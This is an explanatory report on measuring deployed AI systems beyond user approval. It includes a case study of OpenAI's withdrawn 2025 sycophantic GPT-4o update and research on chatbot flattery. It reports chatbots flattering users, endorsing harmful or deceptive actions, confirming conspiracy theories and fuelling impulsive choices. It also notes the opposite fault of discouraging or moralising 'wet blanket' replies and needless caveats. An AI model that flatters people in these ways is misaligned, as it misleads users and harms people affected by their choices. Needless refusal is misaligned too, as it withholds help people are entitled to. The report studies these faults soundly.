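# How to measure deployed AI systems when user acceptance and adoption are not enough

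## What acceptance, accuracy and harm each measure

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the laboratory use for real work or decisions. Organisations that run these systems have to judge whether they work, and the easiest figures to collect are mostly about users, such as how many people open the tool, how they rate it and how much of its output they keep. Checking whether the output is correct takes more effort, and finding out its effects, such as time saved, money lost or people hurt, takes more still. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Users liked OpenAI's 2025 update of ChatGPT, for example, but the company withdrew it.

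### The terms

An invented example helps to keep the terms separate. An accountancy firm gives its staff an AI assistant that fills in clients' tax returns.

| Term | Meaning | At the accountancy firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | How many of the people who could use a system do use it, and how often | 60 of 100 accountants open the assistant every week |
| Satisfaction | What users say or signal about it, in surveys, ratings or thumbs-up clicks | The accountants give it 4.5 out of 5 |
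| Acceptance | Users' willingness to take what it offers, shown by using it, approving of it or keeping its output | They keep 80% of the entries it suggests (its acceptance rate) |
| Accuracy | How often outputs are right when someone checks them against an independent standard | A tax inspector rechecks 1,000 entries and finds 970 correct |
| Outcome measure | A measure of what happened in the world as a result of use | Penalties that clients pay per 1,000 returns |
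| Severity | How bad the consequence of an error is, on a stated scale | 1 for a misspelt street, 10 for income left off the return |
| Error tolerance | How much error of a given kind a deployer will accept, as a limit or as an exchange rate against benefits | At most one return in 1,000 with income left off |
| Baseline | What would have happened without the system, usually the performance of people working unaided | Penalties per 1,000 returns that the same staff prepare by hand |

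Health researchers who study how new practices spread use more precise terms for the first three rows. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) separates adoption, the intention or decision to take something up, from penetration, the number of people it reaches divided by the number eligible. This report uses "adoption" for both. The researchers' term for approval is acceptability. *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* points out that the criterion for acceptability is personal, so two people with different needs can disagree about whether the same practice is acceptable and both be right.

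Accuracy depends heavily on what goes into the test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines it as the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given distribution, so the figure can change when the distribution does. The definition uses "acceptable" rather than "correct" because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes smart glasses that tell blind children who is near them. The face-recognition component had scored above 90% in earlier tests, but the whole system recognised only 10% of people in realistic footage, where they did not always face the camera. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) similarly argues that a published "11% hallucination rate" is of little use unless one knows 11% of what, for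 whom and under which conditions.

### The case for measuring acceptance

Acceptance data cost almost nothing to collect and are available immediately. With a thumbs-up button, users can rate answers without an expert panel or a follow-up period. Their ratings also cover the questions they actually ask, which a test set written a year earlier may not contain.

Users also know things about their own work that an outside examiner does not. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot inside the patient-record system of an American academic medical centre. One physician rejected a summary because it left out the patient's pacemaker, his earlier stents and the cardiogenic shock he had come in with. A test of factual correctness might pass such a summary, since every sentence in it could be true. User judgments also differ from test results for consumer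 chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the three leading platforms have statistically indistinguishable satisfaction scores even though their order on technical leaderboards keeps changing. It suggests that past a certain level of capability, interface, style, content policy and price may matter more to users than a few points on a test. A satisfaction score may therefore miss a real difference in capability.

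Adoption matters because an unused tool helps nobody. *Challenges and Mitigation Strategies in the Development and Feasibility Assessment*, a study of a digital treatment for depression, treats take-up as a step towards clinical results, because even a good treatment will probably not work if it is badly implemented. Low adoption is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that a system is doing little good, but we can conclude much less from high adoption.

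In the hospital data, 1,196 of 74,729 interactions with the chatbot (1.6%) received a thumbs click. Resident doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses were far more likely to rate it. Within cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The pooled rejection rate is 20%, which describes neither group and would change if more physicians rated answers. Unell and colleagues think that the physicians wanted more specific detail and that a high-level summary was enough for the nurse practitioners. That may well be right, but it is also possible that the nurse practitioners missed errors that the physicians caught, and clicks alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

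### When acceptance tracks performance

Acceptance is good evidence of performance when the user can spot errors, learns of them soon, suffers the consequences, and is free to stop using the system. Satellite navigation meets all four conditions. A driver sent down a dead end notices at once, loses their own time, and can switch to another app. Over a few months, people will tend to keep the apps that give good directions.

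Many AI systems fail the first two conditions, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured what happens then in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that people got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, though the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.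 An acceptance rate collected without that feedback would not help anyone decide which assistant to deploy.

Knowing about the errors did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, participants who had seen the assistant get four questions in a row wrong still agreed with it 61% of the time on a fifth question they had been unsure about from the start. Chance would have produced about 40%. In the exit survey, the same group rated the assistant as wrong most of the time.

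The chatbots in this study were instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants, so the exact percentages should not be applied to office use. But feedback on ordinary assistants is scarce for the same reasons. People mostly ask an AI about things they do not know. The results of financial or career advice arrive months later, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's edits. Some questions never get a definite answer.

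*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or steering their decisions, drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings fell well below average if users had acted on Claude's lead or adopted its value judgments, but stayed above average if they had come to believe something false. A plausible explanation is that people know something went wrong when they regret an action, but not when they have adopted a false belief.

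The third condition concerns who bears the consequences of errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model would get wrong almost every time. With nothing at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI 9.2%. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI. In another, participants who could choose whether to ask the AI did so on 88% of the questions, so usage was high for a tool that was nearly always wrong.

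The researchers then added ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and left the payment unchanged when people declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes at every question, requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" rose from 2% to 8% of responses. The stakes made people more careful, but they still declined far less often than the group without AI, which declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. Ten cents is a small sum and film trivia is a narrow subject, and nobody has shown how far larger losses would close the gap.

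Often, an AI system's mistakes don't harm its user. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a rail operator that buys a tool to rank job applicants, and suggests that the operator ask who consistently benefits from the tool and who takes on new risks. A recruiter who accepts the ranking saves an afternoon, while a good applicant ranked two-hundredth loses a job without ever meeting the recruiter. In a deployment like this, the recruiter's satisfaction may be sincere, but it is very weak evidence of the ranking's quality.

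As for freedom to stop, Marcoccia and colleagues ran a version in which the advice appeared automatically, the way a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. When nothing was at stake, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. Everyone sees the advice in such a design, so counting exposure doesn't measure what people wanted. Subtler pressures also make usage a poor measure of what people want. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that companies treat clicks and viewing time as preferences, although they collect this data in environments built to be addictive, where design decisions have already narrowed the choices.

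Even in health care, where researchers are most used to measuring outcomes, they mostly do not check whether approval goes with good results. Proctor and colleagues reviewed 400 studies of how new practices were put into use. Just over half measured acceptability. Only 5.5% examined how any such measure related to clinical outcomes, and none examined how one related to safety.

### Goodhart's law

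A measure that tracks performance today may stop doing so once people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975. Central banks had set targets for monetary quantities that moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on auditing in British universities. Thomas and Uminsky cite English hospitals in the 2000s, which had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were.

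Optimising a measure can stop helping the goal even when nobody games it deliberately. The measure can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is whatever else raises the measure. Users, for example, click thumbs-up for correct answers (G) and also for flattering ones (ξ). A developer who keeps the versions with the highest M selects for both, and once the easy gains in correctness are used up, more of each further gain may come from ξ. How bad this gets depends on how common extreme values of ξ are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimising M stays useful when extreme values are more common in G than in ξ. A deployer cannot tell from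 M alone which case applies, so they also need to measure G independently, at least occasionally.

### Expected harm

Accuracy treats every error alike. To get from errors to harm one needs two more quantities: the chance that an error goes undetected, meaning that the user does not notice it before acting on it, and its severity. For N uses of a system,

H = N × Σ (e × u × s)

where e is the rate of one kind of error, u the share of those errors that go undetected, s their severity, and the sum runs over all kinds of error.

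A more accurate assistant can do more harm than a less accurate one if users miss more of its errors and each missed error is more harmful. In a hypothetical example, two assistants are each used 1,000 times. Assistant A errs in 2% of uses, which is 20 errors. Users miss 10% of them, and each of the 2 missed errors does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 2 units. Assistant B errs in 0.5% of uses, which is 5 errors. Users miss 80% of them, and each of the 4 missed errors does 10 units of harm, for a total of 40 units, twenty times as much as A.

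In 1,000 uses, A's users notice 18 errors and B's users notice one. Anyone who judges by experience will prefer B, so B would score higher on both a satisfaction survey and an accuracy test even though it does more harm. For B to do as little harm as A, its users would have to catch 96% of its errors instead of 20%.

The formula omits some things, such as the work of finding and fixing detected errors. If each correction adds 0.1 units, A's total rises to 3.8 and B's to 40.1, which makes no difference here but could matter for a tool that makes many trivial mistakes. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a fuller account of the costs and benefits of a single task: the value of success times its probability, minus the cost of failure times its probability, minus the time spent (including oversight) and the friction of switching to the tool. It has no separate term for unnoticed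 errors, which account for much of the difference between A and B in the example above.

Whether to use B, which does 40 units of harm, also depends on the human baseline and the deployer's error tolerance. If people working unaided do 60 units of harm on the same 1,000 tasks, B improves on the baseline, though A improves on it far more. But if the deployer's error tolerance is 5 units, B is unacceptable whatever the baseline.

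In practice, u is the hard quantity to obtain, because complaints and corrections reveal only the errors that users noticed. To estimate the rest, someone has to recheck a sample of accepted outputs, or plant known errors and count how many go unnoticed. Errors also differ in how easily users recover from them. When the smart glasses missed a face, wearers easily fixed the problem by looking up, but they were perplexed when the glasses announced people who were no longer there. Microsoft therefore decided that its tests could largely ignore the misses and should concentrate on those announcements.

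### Reading the evidence

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups: ill or healthy, dangerous or safe. Such a system can be wrong in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. The hospital study supplies real counts. Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict, before the chatbot had answered, whether the user would reject the answer. At one setting the results on 427 rated questions were these:

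| | User rejected the answer | User accepted the answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted rejection | 138 | 125 | 263 |
| Model predicted acceptance | 30 | 134 | 164 |
| Total | 168 | 259 | 427 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags (138 of 168, or 82%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (134 of 259, or 52%). Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct (138 of 263, or 52%).

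A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more rejections. At the strictest reported setting, 22 of 25 alarms were correct, but the model caught only 13% of the rejections. At the loosest, it caught all but one rejection but also raised an alarm on 248 of the 259 answers that users later accepted. Choosing the right setting requires an error tolerance, because the choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

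Positive predictive value also depends on how common the cases are. Here users had rejected 39% of the rated answers. If they had rejected only 5%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model would catch 41 of the 50 rejections among 1,000 answers and raise about 458 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. A warning system for a rare event can therefore have good sensitivity even when nearly all its alarms are false.

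People who choose to use a new tool may be keener, more skilled or less busy than people who do not, and any of these differences could explain better results. A randomised trial removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people at random, so their results can show that access to the AI lowered the number of correct answers. Without random assignment, the lower number might only have meant that people who know little about films like to ask an AI. Randomisation does not make up for a badly chosen measure, though. A trial that records only satisfaction can reliably show the tool's effect on satisfaction, but not its effect on accuracy or harm.

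A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the sample was small. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the cardiology physicians who rejected 9 of 10 answers, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives an interval of roughly 60% to 98%. For the nurse practitioners who rejected 1 of 40, it gives about 0.4% to 13%. The intervals are wide but do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The formula assumes that the ratings are independent. If most of the ten ratings came from one cardiologist, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

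## ChatGPT's 2025 update, which users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it four days later. Users in a trial had liked the new version, but after the full release people complained that it praised almost anything they told it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when a franker answer would be more useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update could also fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update.

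### How the update passed its tests

To train an update, OpenAI first teaches the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory.

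Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A change that cuts that share to 70% leaves the frank answer ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69, so a test of that change alone would find nothing wrong. A second change of the same size cuts the share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

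The finished update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covers | What happened in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, but no test tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | The update went on to the next stage |
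| Expert testers | Staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

An A/B test is a randomised trial in which a company gives some of its users the new version and keeps the others on the old one. OpenAI compared the two groups' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it could tell that users liked the update, but not whether they liked it because it helped them or because it flattered them.

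*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account gives no figures for return visits, so the claim that users returned more often rests on what those employees said.

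The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had good scores and satisfied users, and it launched the update despite a few people's negative impressions. It later described this as the wrong call.

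The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

Users had therefore first favoured the update and then helped to end it. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Unlike a click, which records only whether somebody liked an answer, a complaint about a reply like this shows what is wrong with it. But users caught only the most obvious flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March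 version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

### Whether ratings caused the flattery

According to the same reporting, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. That is plausible for this update, but ratings do not explain all the flattery in chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training, testing each copy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate written answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

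Developers choose the written answers that a model imitates, so they can't blame flattery entirely on their users' taste. The study does not show what effect OpenAI's extra signal had, because the three models learned from prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from live clicks in ChatGPT. Some of the imitated answers may also have come from older chatbots that had learned from ratings. A company that stopped training on clicks could still end up with a flattering model, so it needs to measure flattery directly.

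### Measuring flattery

In the simplest test, researchers give the model a user's opinion, have it choose between two positions, and count how often it picks the user's. In another, they challenge a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. Because users are sometimes right, Yang and colleagues counted only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user claim by its validity and stakes so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

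Results depend heavily on which test one uses. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the model GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and ran the same tests on each version:

| Instructions to the model | Agrees with the user's opinion | Still correct after repeated pushback | Tells both sides of one quarrel that they are not at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
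| None (the default) | 71.7% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Put agreement and validation first | 89.5% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All versions scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary exam questions, where no user pressed for an answer. A standard accuracy test would therefore have shown almost no difference between the versions in the first and last rows.

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to test against, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used human judgments as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 11,587 prompts that asked for advice or described something a user had done or planned. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did, on average.

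Some of this material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving deception, law-breaking or other harm. The forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms, but the results held up when the researchers used other human judges.

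### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned 2,405 people to a flattering or an unflattering AI. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels described on Reddit, where users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a live chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

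| Effect of the flattering AI compared with the unflattering one | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The smallest of these effects, the 10% fall, is about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received unflattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Neither making the replies less warm nor telling people that an AI had written them reduced the effect on people's judgment.

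Because participants were randomly assigned, we can be fairly confident that the replies changed their minds. It is harder to say how much harm this did. The unflattering chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour, and no group went without AI, so the percentages do not show how people would have judged themselves unaided. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and being less willing to apologise is only harmful if an apology was due. The researchers measured intentions but did not check whether anyone later made peace.

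*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

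Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which a single flattering conversation did not make participants put more blame on the other person in a conflict. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results in *Science*, but that study compared the flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, while Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral one. Some of the large effects in the *Science* experiments may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

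### How much flattery users want

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss public policy with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy first scored lower than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). A developer using these ratings in an A/B test would have rejected the version that best kept to correct answers under pressure. The experiment cannot show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or a colder way of expressing it.

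But Naveed and Fain found that the versions told to be more agreeable than the default earned no higher ratings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI or a chat with one told to flatter more. Participants found the more flattering AI less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

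Together, these results suggest that approval rises with flattery up to roughly the level of today's default models, then plateaus or falls. A company guided by user approval would therefore have little reason to make its models much more flattering and no reason to make them franker.

Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary AI with no chat at all, which helps in judging harm. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with it than if they had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. A flattering assistant can therefore be better than no assistant, at least for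 decisions like these. The finding can't be assumed to hold for a quarrel with one's sister, because the user gives the assistant only one side of it.

### Approval before and after acting

Experiments use paid volunteers, but *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude ratings introduced earlier, used 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the risks being studied hardly arise, such as purely technical ones. Another graded the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to Claude, or hand over a personal decision or action. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human rater's.

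Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations, so a single satisfaction score for the whole product is a poor measure of the conversations where the risk is highest.

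The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Ratings were high for risky conversations but lower once users had acted on Claude's suggestions. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote that they regretted it instantly.

Part of that drop comes from the method. The researchers often had to rely on expressions of regret to decide that an action had gone against a user's values, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. This group excludes users who sent the message and were pleased with it, as well as those who regretted it but never returned to say so. The result therefore does not show how often people regret acting on such advice.

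The researchers could identify false beliefs even when users showed no regret, for example when a user told Claude that it had opened their eyes. Most of these users kept believing, and their ratings stayed high. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

Such ratings do not necessarily produce a worse model. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which developers use to predict which of several answers is better. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the risky kind of reply, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the risky kind was selected, so the preference model did not much favour these answers, as users had, or discourage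 them.

### Whether overriding users is paternalistic

A company that refuses to provide a flattering assistant to adults who like one seems to be deciding what is good for them. Some evidence supports this objection. Users in the Claude study mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgment voluntarily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 its default model in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

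One answer is that users change their minds. If people approve of advice when they receive it but disapprove after acting on it, a company that withholds it is following their more informed judgment. The Claude data support this only in part. Some people regretted what they did, but the researchers found many of them through their regret, so the data cannot show that most users would want the advice withheld. The answer also fails for users who come to hold false beliefs, because they continue to approve. OpenAI's first response to the April episode was a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, which might detect a message the user later regretted but would miss a conspiracy theory the user still believed.

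A better answer for false beliefs is that the approval rests on a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks the police are watching them likes a chatbot that confirms it because they think the confirmation is true, so correcting the belief gives them what they were asking for. Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the *Science* experiments often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI.

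Preventing harm to others is not paternalism, because paternalism means protecting people from their own choices. A friend who never receives an apology because of a chatbot's advice did not choose to use the chatbot and cannot rate its response.

The objection seems right about warmth and reassurance. If users want a gentle tone and know they are getting one, a company has little reason to overrule them. By late 2025 OpenAI let users choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This choice is safe only if the friendly setting is as accurate as the candid one, which a company can check by running the same pushback test on both. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of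 increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Counting users in crisis

Flattery is most dangerous for people who are already unwell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain all of these cases. OpenAI was not looking for such conversations at the time.

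In October 2025 it published estimates of how common they were, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, which gives these numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
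| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up.

None of these figures shows how many people ChatGPT harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any given week even without chatbots, and the estimates include no baseline to subtract. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. The figures also don't distinguish people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline from people whose delusions it encouraged.

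Some of those counted may not be in crisis. Suppose that 500 people in a million are, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. It would flag 400 of the 500, along with about 500 people who are not in crisis. The reported rate would be 0.09%, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same general point, and adds that even small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

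OpenAI's other measurements are closer to harm because they assess ChatGPT's replies. Clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its own standards had become 65% to 80% less common in real traffic. These results are evidence about the error rate, but they don't show what happened to the people who received the replies.

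The technology newsletter Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures within a year to show whether its changes had reduced harm. Lower percentages would be weak evidence that they had, because the users and the detection methods will also have changed. An A/B test that compared later signs of crisis between users of a more validating version and users of a less validating one would give much stronger evidence.

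Such a test would need roughly 2.3 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in something that affects 0.07% of users. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a trial on "a small number" of them, as in April 2025, would have been far too small.

Usage figures also cannot show whether a chatbot is good for its users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and on average those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but these heavy users would still look like the product's greatest success in adoption figures.

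### Tests that can stop a release

A blocking test stops a release if the system fails it, however good the other results are. OpenAI already had such tests in April 2025, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' impressions. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

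In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the new test sets. The announcement gave no minimum score for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests can block a release.

During 2026 the laboratories made their tests more like real use. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI estimated how often the model produced forbidden content, using both deliberately difficult prompts and a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with users' identities removed. A company needs both kinds of test because difficult prompts reveal differences between models, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average use.

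According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company now runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before answering, because that setting covers the vast majority of usage. The same document introduced separate tests for users under 18, which by September included emotional reliance.

Laboratories also began to report the opposite fault. A test that counted only flattery would give a perfect score to a model that contradicted everybody. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that it gave "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, slightly more often. OpenAI also checks whether its models refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats. Measuring both faults lets a company see when it has traded one for the other, and partly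 answers the charge of paternalism.

A poor test result still does not always delay a release. In tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also in June 2026, Anthropic found that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. OpenAI had made the same kind of quick repair on the Sunday night in April 2025, but it had needed a weekend of public use to find the problem. Anthropic's change protects only people who use its own website or app, because other companies' products built on the same models do not include that system prompt.

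## Coding and office assistants: suggestions accepted, tokens used and time saved

A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer, but a coding assistant can also record what the user did with it. Early versions of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, suggested code as programmers typed. The acceptance rate was the share of these suggestions that programmers inserted.

### What GitHub's acceptance rate predicts

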